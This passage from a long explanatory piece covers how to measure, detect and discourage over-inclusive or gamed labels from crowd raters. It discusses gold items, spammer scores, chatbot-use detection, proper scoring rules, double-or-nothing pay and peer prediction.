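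These rates are uncertain when the customer has few gold items. Suppose the lenient rater flags 12 of 40 clean gold items. Her measured rate is 0.30, but the margin of error is about 0.14, so her true rate could plausibly be from 0.16 to 0.44. Even if the customer knew her recall exactly, her d′ could be from 1.4 to 2.3. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 300 clean items.

Forty items are enough to spot the uninformative rater, who would flag about 36 of them, but too few to rank ordinary raters. If a customer blocked everyone who flagged more than 12 of the 40, about 4% of the raters whose true rate is only 0.20 would be blocked by chance, or about 20 out of 500 such raters.

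### Gold items and ordinary items

Good results on gold items show how a rater works on the rest only if she treats both alike. The customer can check this from the share of ordinary items she flags, which should be about

base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

The able rater should flag 13.5% of the ordinary items if the base rate is 10%, and still only 22% if it is really 20%. If she flags 60% of them, or 1%, she is probably treating them differently from the other items. She may also spend a different amount of time on each.

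A stronger check is to have experts label a random sample of ordinary items after the raters have finished. The raters could not have recognised these as gold items, because the experts had not yet labelled them. The sample also gives the customer an estimate of the base rate. This check costs more than reusing old gold items, but the customer needs it only for raters whose work matters a lot or looks odd.

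### Changing the pay for a random half

The last step in the audit is to change the incentive for a random half of the raters, for example by deducting points for false alarms. If their criterion rises and their sensitivity stays the same, the old pay scheme was causing some of the extra flags. A rise in sensitivity suggests they are now looking more carefully. If nothing changes, the raters may be unable to do better, may be following the instructions instead of the money, or may not have noticed the new rule. If they improve only on gold items, they have probably learnt to recognise those items.

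An honest rater and one who games the score could both respond to new pay, though, since they differ only in what they believe the customer wants. The customer could therefore keep the pay the same for another group and tell them how many false alarms she will accept to catch one more fault. A rater who had misunderstood her wishes should then become stricter, while one who already knew the extra flags were useless would have no reason to stop. This test isn't perfect, because an honest rater who needs the money may not feel able to ignore the score. None of the bonus experiments described above included such a group.

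These comparisons work better for groups than for individuals. Suppose raters' true false-alarm rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 50 raters in each half and 40 clean gold items per rater, the customer could measure the difference between the halves to within about 0.07, which is precise enough to show how a score affects the group. For one rater before and after a change, the margin of error would be about 0.20, which is too wide to identify who is gaming the score.

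### Bias that a customer can correct

Some researchers combine a rater's two rates into one number. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose answers don't depend on whether the item is faulty. She may be guessing, she may have misunderstood the task, or she may be a computer program. For yes/no tasks, their spammer score is

(hit rate − false-alarm rate)²

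The score runs from 0 for a pure spammer to 1 for a perfect rater. The able rater scores 0.72, the lenient one 0.36 and the uninformative one 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on the base rate.

Squaring the difference gives credit to a rater who mixes up yes and no. If she flags 10% of the faulty items and 90% of the sound ones, she scores 0.64, because a customer who notices the pattern can reverse her labels. Raykar and Yu call such raters malicious, but someone who misread which button means "faulty" would produce the same pattern. In one of their datasets, 39 raters decided which of two blue birds appeared in each of 108 photographs. One rater ranked last by accuracy but in the middle by spammer score, because this person had good judgement but gave the labels the wrong way round.

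A low score can still come from extreme leniency. If the lenient rater relaxed her cut-off until she found 99% of the faults, she would also flag 70% of the sound items. Her score would drop from 0.36 to 0.08, close to a spammer's, though her d′ would still be 1.81. A customer should check both the score and d′ before concluding that a rater knows nothing.

Raykar and Yu also calculate a 95% confidence interval for each rater's score and rank raters by its lower end, so someone who has labelled only a few items can't easily reach the top by luck. Their later paper, *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), uses a similar score in a program that removes spammers step by step and estimates the right labels from the remaining raters. In their tests, the program was at least as accurate as earlier methods and needed far fewer raters.

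Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, approach the problem through the customer's remaining doubt. As Raykar and Yu describe the method, it has three steps:

1. Take each label the rater gave and work out how likely the item is to be faulty, given her known error rates and the base rate.
2. Calculate the expected cost of the mistakes that this remaining doubt would cause.
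3. Average the cost over all her labels.

Suppose both kinds of mistake carry a one-point penalty and the base rate is 10%. Without any rater, the expected penalty is 0.18 per item. The able rater's labels reduce it to 0.08, the lenient rater's reduce it to 0.15, and the uninformative rater's leave it at 0.18. If the lenient rater used her stricter cut-off, with a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the expected penalty would be 0.14. Her spammer score would be 0.36 at either cut-off, so it would not reflect this difference.

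The method separates bias that the customer can undo from error that she can't. If a rater always chooses the opposite label, or always rates the severity of a fault one step too high, the customer can translate the answers and lose no information, as long as each answer corresponds to only one true label. The rater's expected cost is then zero, even though every label was wrong. The customer can't undo random mistakes this way. She can partly correct for leniency by treating each of the lenient rater's 360 flags as only 25% likely to be right, but the labels don't show which flags the rater was sure of.

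### Traces of gaming

None of these scores shows why a rater's labels are poor, but each way of gaming a score works under particular rules and tends to leave distinct signs.

| What the rater does | When it pays | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | Only hits count | The same answer on faulty and clean items |
| Splits one fault into several | Pay per mark | Touching or overlapping marks, with no more faults found |
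| Marks up to a cap | Pay per mark, with a limit | Many clean items with exactly the maximum number of marks |
| Writes vague flags | Only flags that a checker disproves lose money | Identical wording on many items, and checkers who can't find the fault |
| Works hard only on gold items | A bonus or access to work depends on them | Slower and better work on gold items than on ordinary ones that experts check later |
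| Copies another rater | Pay for agreement | The same unusual mistakes, or a shared location |
| Asks a chatbot | It saves time under almost any rule | Pasted text, or labels that repeat the chatbot's mistakes |

Most of these traces can have innocent causes. Touching marks may come from a rater who thought she should mark each word separately, and some items contain as many faults as the cap allows. Clean items are more useful for this check, since an honest rater should seldom reach the cap on them. The planet hunters paid per mark averaged fewer than two marks per curve, so marking up to the cap can't have been common among them.

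To detect copying, the customer can compare raters' mistakes. If two raters each flag 30% of clean items and their mistakes are independent, both should flag about 9% of the same items, or three or four in every 40 clean items. If one copies the other, they will share about 12. Some clean items fool nearly everyone, so honest raters will share more than 9%. Other pairs of raters are therefore a better comparison for a suspicious pair than the calculated figure.

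*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examines real spammers in two datasets whose organisers had already identified them from several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks. In one, 123 people judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and the organisers classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the other, a survey of people working on Amazon's marketplace, they classed 40 of 207 as spammers. Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly, so an audit that looks only for erratic answers would miss them.

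### Chatbot use

Researchers have measured chatbot use mainly in surveys with written answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed and pasted. An estimated under 10% of people on Prolific had used a chatbot for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon's marketplace. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so this common entry requirement did little to keep out chatbot users.

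When Xu and Malkin asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. On Amazon's marketplace, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the data. They had no proof of who had used a chatbot, and each group had only about 50 people.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific. In three studies between May and July 2025, with 928 participants, about 9% submitted text they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. These people were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, possibly because they were hiding their real location. They also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher on the tasks. Gold items are therefore a weak defence against chatbots, since a rater who uses a chatbot may do unusually well on them.

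Estimates of how many participants are fully automated vary more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint covering 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, found 11% to 16% on Amazon's marketplace and 1% or less everywhere else. The automated participants it found looked more like old-fashioned scripts than chatbots, and differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times as much as automation. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that Prolific had funded the study, employed two of its authors and supplied the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots can complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't test the detector.

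*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, another 2026 preprint, reports much higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of participants failing its tests for AI agents, depending on the platform. But 2.4% of people tested in person also failed. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag honest people online at that same rate, nearly 40% of those who failed on the platform with the lowest failure rate would have been honest. On the one with the highest, only a small share would have been.

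It is unclear how much any of this depends on pay. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered an experiment with about 3,000 people that runs until the end of the year and may help answer the question.

Keystrokes are of little use when raters only click "faulty" or "sound". For such tasks, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for agreement between raters that a chatbot's labels don't account for. The customer has a chatbot label the items, then groups them by label. Within each group, she measures how often a rater's answer matches another rater's answer on the same item, and subtracts how often it matches the other rater's answer on a different item.

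Suppose the chatbot has called a group of items sound, but 10% of them are faulty. Honest raters find 70% of these faults and wrongly flag 10% of the sound items. Two honest raters agree 80% of the time when they judge the same item and 73% of the time when they judge different items, so both seem to be noticing something that the chatbot missed. A rater who copies the chatbot calls every item sound. She agrees with an honest rater 84% of the time, more often than honest raters agree with each other. But she agrees just as often when they judge different items, so she scores zero.

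Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it performed better than the alternatives on mixed crowds. Its main assumption held in their data when the customer and the cheats used the same chatbot. The method should catch raters who copy the chatbot on some items and work honestly on the rest. It gives much weaker guarantees against a rater who judges every item herself and then flags any that either she or the chatbot rated as faulty.

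Zhang and colleagues consider that strategy too complicated to be common, but a recall bonus would reward it. If the rater and the chatbot each had a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and made independent mistakes, flagging everything that either one flagged would give a recall of 0.91 and a false-alarm rate of 0.19. Those labels may work well for finding faults, but a customer who paid to learn what people think would be getting some of the chatbot's judgments instead.

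### When the odd one out is honest

A rater who disagrees with the customer about what counts as harmful will look lenient in an audit, because her extra flags land on items the customer considers clean. She may look even worse if the customer judges her by how often she agrees with other raters. Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters of this kind and found that they often removed people with minority opinions instead of spammers. But someone who gives the most common answer to every question can agree with the others quite well.

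In the harmful-language data, two of the three filters identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed few people. In the survey data, none did better than removing nobody. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved further from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise removing fewer than 5%, even though spammers made up 15% and 19% of the raters in their data.

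Customers can reply that many labelling tasks have right answers, and that a rater who keeps disagreeing with everyone else on those tasks is probably wrong. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial raters who answered at random, all three filters found them fairly well. The paper's warning applies most clearly to questions of opinion or taste. It also rests on only two datasets, because most projects hadn't kept the answers of people they rejected, and the organisers may have misclassified some raters in those two.

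For a flagging task, a sensible compromise is to test raters only on items where the answer is beyond dispute and not to score their opinions on doubtful ones. The customer can also look at what a rater flags. She is more likely to have a different standard if her extra flags are nearly all on one kind of item, such as jokes about religion, than if they are spread equally across every kind. The customer can also ask her to explain a few of them, which takes little time.

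Dropping a rater's labels also does her less harm than blocking her or withholding her pay. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using a chatbot. Not all researchers are so cautious. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online crowds. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed chatbot use. Their most common clues were writing that looked like AI and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Seventeen had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld pay.

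Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalising workers on such unreliable signals. Fast work may well be a good reason to leave out an answer, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it. A wrongly rejected rater loses her fee, and her approval rate falls. Raters who learn that customers reject unusual-looking work also have a reason to give the answers they expect everyone else to give.

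## Payment rules that reward honest confidence

The simplest way to stop raters from flagging too much is to set the penalty for a wrong flag according to how bad a false alarm really is for the customer compared with a miss. If she thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, she can pay 3 cents for each right flag and deduct 1 cent for each wrong one. The rater's threshold for flagging is then 0.25, the same as the customer's.

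Under this scheme, a rater's pay rises and falls with how much her flags are worth to the customer. The rater who sorted 1,000 items into five groups would earn $1.30 by flagging the 50 likeliest, $1.80 by flagging 100 and $1.60 by flagging 200. If she flagged everything, she would lose $5.76.

Taking money away is difficult in practice because, as Shah and Zhou (2016) note in *Double or Nothing*, crowdsourcing platforms let customers pay raters but not fine them. The customer could instead start each rater with a bonus and deduct from it. That works only while some of the bonus is left, because a rater with a zero balance loses nothing by a wrong flag.

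The customer could also pay 3 cents for each right flag and 1 cent for each sound item the rater leaves alone. The threshold is still 0.25 and nobody loses money, but this scheme is expensive. On the same 1,000 items, a rater would earn $8.94 for flagging nothing and $10.74 at best.

Most customers can score only gold items, and this can shift the threshold for flagging. Suppose one in ten ordinary items is faulty, but half the gold items are. The odds of a fault are then nine times as high among the items that affect the rater's pay. If she notices this, she earns the most by flagging any item with more than a 3.6% chance of being faulty, judged by the fault rate among ordinary items. To bring her threshold back to 25%, the customer would have to raise the penalty from 1 cent to 9. Using gold items with the same share of faults as ordinary items is simpler, but the customer then needs more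 of them to measure recall.

### When raters dislike losses

A rater who minds a loss twice as much as she enjoys an equal gain has a threshold of 0.40 under the 3-and-1 scheme. She would leave alone an item she thinks is 30% likely to be faulty, although the customer wants it flagged. The customer could halve the penalty to correct for this, but raters probably differ in how much they mind losses, and the threshold for those who weigh losses and gains equally would fall to 0.14.

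Other raters may leave. In the face-marking experiment, many raters who saw their mistakes on gold photographs left after a few images, and a fine for each mistake might drive away more. The customer gains if careless raters leave, but a careful rater may also leave if she loses money because the customer's "right" answer was wrong.

### Asking for a probability

The customer learns from a flag only that the rater's belief was above some threshold. If the rater states a probability instead, the customer can choose the threshold later, and can vary it for different uses. The customer then needs a payment rule that makes it worthwhile for the rater to state the probability honestly.

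A proper scoring rule does this. Under such a rule, a rater gets the highest expected score by reporting what she really believes. One of the simplest is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. If x is 1 for a faulty item and 0 for a sound one, and the rater reports probability q, her score is

1 − (x − q)²

Suppose a rater believes an item is 30% likely to be faulty. If she reports 0.30, she scores 0.51 if the item is faulty and 0.91 if it is sound, so her expected score is 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91, or 0.79. If she reports 0.60, she scores 0.84 if it is faulty and 0.64 if it is sound, so her expected score is 0.70. In general, her expected score drops by the square of the difference between her report and her belief, so exaggerating in either direction lowers it.

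*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) notes that weather forecasting and prediction markets use proper scoring rules because the true outcome eventually becomes known. In labelling tasks, only the gold items have known answers, but a rater who can't tell which items are gold has reason to be honest about every item.

However, the incentive to be exact is weak. If a perfect score is worth 2 cents, a rater who believes 0.30 loses an average of 0.02 cents by reporting 0.20, but 0.72 cents by reporting 0.90. The rule therefore probably discourages gross exaggeration better than it encourages careful thought about small differences in confidence.

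### Extra weight on faults

A customer who cares most about misses may want the score on faulty items to count for more. Suppose she multiplies it by w and leaves the score on sound items as it is. For a rater with belief p, the best report is no longer p but

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 3, a rater who believes the probability is 0.30 does best to report 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56, because the weight triples the odds she should report.

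| Rater's belief | Best report if faults count 3 times | Best report if faults count 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The same thing happens with any proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2011 that a proper rule stops being proper if its weight depends on the outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) applies their result to forecasts of extreme events. If people judge forecasters only on occasions when an extreme event happened, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. A customer who scores raters only on faulty gold items gives them the same incentive. Sound items then have zero weight, so a rater does best by reporting 1 for every item.

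A score that favours recall therefore distorts stated probabilities as well as flags. The customer can at least recover the rater's belief from a report of q by calculating q / (q + w(1 − q)), which turns 0.56 back into 0.30.

This works only if raters follow the rule. In the dot experiment, people shifted only about a third of the way to the criterion that paid best. A rater who ignored the weight and honestly reported 0.30 would appear, after the correction, to believe 0.125. The customer would then fail to flag an item that should have been flagged. She could measure how far raters had shifted by comparing their reports with the answers to gold items.

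It is better to avoid the distortion. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) describes weighted rules for weather forecasts that remain proper. In one of them, by Holzmann and Klar, the scorer uses the weight to convert the forecast, then scores the converted version. A customer could do the same for her raters. When a rater reports 0.30, the customer's program changes it to 0.56 and applies the triple weight to that. Since 0.56 gets the best expected score for someone who believes 0.30, the rater has no reason to report anything other than 0.30.

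The customer can also give some items extra weight based on anything she knows before the answer comes in. For example, she could pay triple for every item about medicines, whether or not it turns out to be faulty. This rewards care on those items without rewarding exaggeration.

### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou don't ask for exact probabilities, partly because people are better at choosing among a few levels of confidence than at putting a number on it. Their simplest rule gives raters one extra option, "I'm not sure", and makes it worthwhile to choose it whenever their confidence is below a level the customer has set. It works as follows:

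1. The customer chooses a confidence threshold T and a maximum bonus, and mixes G gold items into the work.
2. On each item, the rater either answers or skips by choosing "I'm not sure".
3. The bonus starts at the maximum multiplied by T once for each gold item.
4. Each right answer on a gold item divides the bonus by T, and each skip leaves it unchanged.
5. One wrong answer on a gold item reduces the bonus to zero.

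With a threshold (T) of 0.5, three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Suppose a rater has answered two gold items correctly and has 40 cents. If she is 60% sure of the third, answering gives her an expected 48 cents (60% of 80), so she should answer. If she is 40% sure, it gives her 32 cents, so she should skip. Answering multiplies her expected bonus by her confidence divided by T, so the threshold stays the same regardless of her earlier answers. The cut-off bonuses described earlier lack this property.

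Losing everything after one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou started from a much milder condition, which they call "no free lunch". It requires only that a rater get the minimum payment if every gold item she answered was wrong. They proved that their rule is the only one that meets this condition and makes raters answer exactly when their confidence is above T.

The proof starts from a rater whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

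T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if she skips

If a rater gets one gold item wrong and skips the others, the condition sets her pay at zero, assuming that zero is the minimum. If she had answered one of the skipped items instead, then by the equation her pay for a right answer and her pay for a wrong one must average to zero. Since neither can be negative, both must be zero. The same argument applies to each remaining skipped item, so one mistake always reduces her pay to zero, however many other items she gets right. If she makes no mistakes, then by the equation a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

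A customer who drops the condition can use an additive rule that also makes honest skipping worthwhile. With three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the rule would pay a third of 80 cents for each right answer, T times that amount for each skip, and nothing for a wrong answer. But someone who guesses at random between two options would earn 40 cents on average, against 10 cents under double or nothing. With ten gold items, the average would still be 40 cents under the additive rule but less than a tenth of a cent under double or nothing. Shah and Zhou proved that no other rule with the right threshold pays random guessers as little as double or nothing does.

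The rule also makes pay riskier for honest raters. Someone who is justifiably 90% sure of each of the ten gold answers would still have a 65% chance of getting nothing. Shah and Zhou reply that raters do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their pay soon evens out. That is less help to a rater who tries one task, gets nothing and leaves. Raters who dislike risk would also need to be more confident before answering. If doubling the money is worth only 1.4 times as much to a rater, she should answer only when she is at least 71% sure.

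Shah and Zhou also extend the rule to several levels of confidence, which softens the penalty. In one version that fits their formulas, a rater who says she is "absolutely sure" has her bonus multiplied by 1.5 if she is right and loses it all if she is wrong. If she says she is "moderately sure", her bonus is multiplied by 1.33 if she is right and by 0.67 if she is wrong. She should choose "moderately sure" when her confidence is between 0.5 and 0.8, and "absolutely sure" when it is above 0.8.

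### The experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rules in nine tasks on Amazon's marketplace. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, national leaders and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and transcribing number plates and speech. In each task, 35 people worked under each of three payment arrangements, for a total of 945 rater-task pairs. The first arrangement paid a fixed amount per correct answer and didn't let raters skip questions. The second had the "I'm not sure" option with the double-or-nothing rule, and the third added levels of confidence.

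Raters who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the items they answered, at similar or lower cost. This is partly automatic, because a skipped item can't be wrong. So Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes among groups of 3 to 11 raters in the five multiple-choice tasks. When raters could skip, the majority vote was wrong less often in most cases, and in many it was wrong only half as often.

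The experiments do not separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the "I'm not sure" option. No group had the option with ordinary pay, so raters might have skipped hard items even without the threat of losing their bonus. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary. People who encounter a rule for a few minutes, with at most a few dollars at stake, can't be expected to understand it fully, and the researchers doubted that moderately different amounts would have changed much. They also received several friendly comments from raters and no complaints, but only people who did the task could comment, so this is weak evidence about those whom the rule put off.

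### Leaving an item alone is not skipping it

In a flagging task, a rater may leave an item unflagged because she is certain it is sound, because she is unsure, or because she hasn't read it. Under double or nothing, only being unsure should count as a skip. The customer therefore needs to give raters three buttons: "faulty", "sound" and "not sure".

The threshold must also be above 0.5. With only two possible answers, one is always at least 50% likely, so at a threshold of 0.5 the rater would never gain by answering "not sure". With a threshold of 0.75, she should answer "faulty" above a probability of 0.75, "sound" below 0.25 and "not sure" in between. A customer who thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm can then send both the "faulty" and the "not sure" items to a second reader, because these are exactly the items with at least a 25% chance of being faulty. The rater has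 had no reason to exaggerate any of them.

Rare faults also let raters earn money without reading the items. If one gold item in ten is faulty, a rater who answers "sound" to everything has a 73% chance of getting three gold items right. With a maximum of 80 cents, she would earn 58 cents on average. Shah and Zhou's result about random guessers doesn't apply to her, because she isn't guessing at random. Making half the gold items faulty would cut her average to 10 cents, but would also shift the threshold for raters who noticed the change.

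The customer could keep a single "flag" button and treat every unflagged item as a skip. A right flag would then divide the bonus by T, and a wrong one would reduce it to zero. This gives a flagging threshold of T, but a rater who never opens an item keeps the starting bonus, and the customer can't tell whether she judged the items sound or didn't look at them.

*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) deals with a related case, in which raters can tick several answers to one question. The rater gets only the minimum payment if she leaves out the right answer to any gold question. Otherwise, her pay depends on how many options she ticked. If it didn't, she would do best to tick every option, just as a rater paid only for recall does best to flag every item.

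### Paying for agreement with other raters

All the rules so far need gold items, but for some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, the customer may have no right answer to compare with. She can instead compare each rater's answer with another randomly chosen rater's answer to the same item. Economists call this peer prediction.

The simplest version pays a fixed amount whenever the two raters' answers match. Faltings and colleagues show that this rewards honesty only if the rater, after looking at the item, thinks her own answer is also the one the other rater is most likely to give. This condition often fails for rare or disputed faults. Suppose a rater finds a joke offensive but thinks only 30% of other raters would. She would expect to match another rater 30% of the time by flagging it and 70% by leaving it alone, so answering honestly would cost her more than half her expected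 pay.

Paying raters simply for agreeing thus favours the common answer. Where most items are sound, raters flag too few items, the opposite of a recall bonus's effect. The email project avoided this by paying for matching marks but not for matching blanks.

Faltings and colleagues developed the peer truth serum, which pays more when raters agree on a rare answer. It divides the payment for a match by that answer's share of all answers so far. If 10% of answers so far are "faulty" and the rest are "sound", a match on "faulty" pays 10 points and a match on "sound" pays 1.11.

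| What the rater saw | Chance that the other rater flags | Expected points for "faulty" | Expected points for "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she didn't look | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A joke she finds offensive | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| A joke she finds harmless | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

The rater now does best by flagging the joke she finds offensive, even though she thinks most people would disagree. If she hasn't looked at the joke, she expects one point whatever she answers, so the customer can subtract one point from every payment to reduce her average pay to zero. Faltings and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, no other kind of rule has these properties.

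For a yes/no question, the main assumption is only that a rater who finds the joke offensive will then think it more likely that another rater will too. She must also know how common each answer is and expect the other rater to answer honestly.

But the customer can't choose the threshold. With two possible answers, a flag pays better whenever the rater thinks the other rater is more likely to flag this item than an average item. In the example, an 11% chance that the other rater will flag it is enough. The theory assumes that each rater has a clear impression, so it doesn't cover items that look only slightly suspicious. A rater who thinks in probabilities might flag many of them. A rule meant to protect minority opinions could therefore lead to too many flags when faults are rare.

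Raters could also coordinate by all flagging everything. They would then match every time and at first earn 10 points per item. Their pay would fall as flags became common, but nobody would gain by being the only one to stop. In simulations of a network of air pollution sensors, Faltings and colleagues found that gaming the rule required a majority of the participants. That may be reassuring for a large anonymous crowd, though the planet hunters found each other on web forums during the pilot.

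A rule called correlated agreement, like the test for chatbot copying, subtracts matches on different items from matches on the same item. Someone who gives every item the same answer, such as by flagging everything, therefore averages zero.

### When only high scores earn a bonus

These guarantees apply to average scores, so they may not hold if the customer pays a bonus only for scores above a cut-off. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rater paid this way under the peer truth serum may prefer to give the rarest answer every time.

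Suppose again that 10% of answers are flags, and that two honest raters both flag 6% of items. An honest rater then earns the 10-point payment on 6% of items, while someone who flags everything earns it on 10%. The honest rater still averages more per item, 1.56 points against 1. But on a batch of 20 items, she has only a 2.9% chance of averaging 2.5 points or more, while the rater who flags everything has a 4.3% chance. If a prize requires an average that high, flagging everything gives a better chance of winning it. At a more ordinary cut-off of 1.5 points, the honest rater would be much more likely to win.

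Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which an honest rater has at least as good a chance as anyone else of passing, whatever the cut-off. They found that none of the existing rules they examined guaranteed this without strong assumptions. One solution is to pay raters by lottery, so that a rater with twice the score has twice the chance of winning a fixed prize. Only the average score then matters, and anyone who prefers more money to less should be honest. Luck decides much of each rater's pay under this scheme, but splitting the items into several groups and holding a small lottery for each reduces its effect.

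Their other repair, enforced agreement, suits flagging better. The customer decides beforehand how many "faulty" and "sound" answers each rater's batch should contain. If the quota is 10 flags and a rater makes 30, the program changes 20 of them at random to "sound" before comparing her answers with another rater's. Extra flags then don't help her, and the random changes may remove some of her good ones. The full guarantee holds only for questions with two answers. When the researchers compared rules for such questions, even a crude half-and-half quota distinguished effort from guessing better in most settings than other rules with the same guarantee.

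### Tests with paid raters

Two experiments on Amazon's marketplace suggest that paying for uncommon answers can help. In an earlier study that Faltings and colleagues describe, people answered a series of similar questions. When the right answer was 100 for the first ten questions but 50 for the eleventh, people tended to guess too high on the eleventh. An extra reward for uncommon answers removed this bias.

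Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested whether the idea works without any formula. They asked 1,135 people to label the main emotion in each of ten tweets, choosing from 20 emotions, "no emotion" and "other". Everyone earned 50 cents and could win another 10. At random, people got either easy tweets or difficult ones, such as sarcastic ones, and one of six descriptions of what would earn the bonus:

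- answers that showed extra effort
- answers that were extremely accurate according to experts
- answers that professors approved
- answers that agreed with other workers'
- answers that were "more surprisingly common" among workers than collectively predicted
- answers that agreed with other workers' and were also novel

On the easy tweets, the description made no clear difference. On the difficult ones, people who had to be both "novel" and in agreement with others agreed with their peers more than any other group. Their labels were also correct most often, but the lead was clear only over the group asked for extra effort. The "surprisingly common" description, which is closer to the theory, didn't work as well, perhaps because few people understood it.

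The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Each of the twelve groups had about 95 people. Madjiheurem and colleagues had no independent answers, so they counted a label as correct if it was popular among the participants themselves. Since nobody had to work out a payment, the experiment tested the effect of a sentence about the bonus more than the peer truth serum. People may simply have read the difficult tweets more carefully because an answer that is both shared and novel sounds hard to find. The researchers didn't measure whether rare emotions became more common in the labels, the change that would matter most to a customer worried about over-inclusion.

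More recent work applies peer prediction to AI models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends it as one way to deal with inattentive or strategic labellers in human feedback. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores the models themselves, by how much each model's answer helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Neither use shows how people respond when their pay depends on such a score.

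*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a substitute for gold items in tasks where people compare two answers. The developer shows a user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and checks how often the user prefers the stronger model's answer. No single comparison has a known correct choice, since the weaker model sometimes does better, but a user who shows no preference for either model over many comparisons is probably not paying attention. The users are unpaid, so the developer uses the result to filter and weight their choices instead of rewarding them.

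## Filtering and correcting over-inclusive labels afterwards

A customer could also reward recall on purpose and remove the false flags later. Somebody can check and delete a flag on a sound item, but probably nobody will look again at a faulty item that the rater didn't flag. Some astronomers make the same choice. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a program that separates real events in the sky from false detections. Its developers accept some extra false detections because later filters can catch them, and missing a real event is usually worse.

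The lenient rater from the earlier examples has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. In 1,000 items with 100 faults, she sends a checker 360 flags, 90 of them correct. At her stricter cut-off she would send 160, 70 of them correct. With the lenient cut-off, the checker therefore reviews 200 more items and can confirm at most 20 more faults, which is at least ten extra checks for each additional fault.

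### Letting raters check each other

The checkers can simply be other raters. Suppose five raters, all as lenient as this one, judge every item and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for keeping a flag | Faults flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 90 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Three of five agree | 99 | 147 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
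| Four of five agree | 92 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| All five agree | 59 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

Requiring four votes out of five gives better precision and slightly better recall than using one rater. The email project's agreement rule relied on the same effect.

Five stricter raters would do nearly as well, though. With a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 each, a simple majority of them would flag 84 faults and 8 sound items. If a miss counts for three points and a false alarm for one, the lenient five's mistakes total 52 points and the stricter five's total 57. Since the customer can loosen the final labels by requiring fewer votes, she gains little by paying each rater to be lenient.

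### When everyone flags the same doubtful items

A recall bonus gives all raters the same reason to flag the same items, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, 100 had a 0.2 chance of being faulty. If five raters all estimate that chance for those items, they should flag none of them under F1 and all of them under F2. About 80 of the 100 flagged items would then be flagged wrongly, and no voting rule could remove them because all five raters would have flagged them.

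Voting also works much less well when raters' errors partly overlap. Suppose each rater still flags 30% of the sound items, but 200 of the 900 look just like real faults. Each rater flags 90% of those 200 and 13% of the rest. Requiring four votes now keeps 92 faults and 185 sound items, so precision is 0.33, compared with 0.77 if the raters' errors were independent. Requiring all five keeps 59 faults and 118 sound items, so the customer loses about a third of the remaining faults without improving precision. If she assumed the raters were independent, she would think a unanimous flag was 96% likely to be right.

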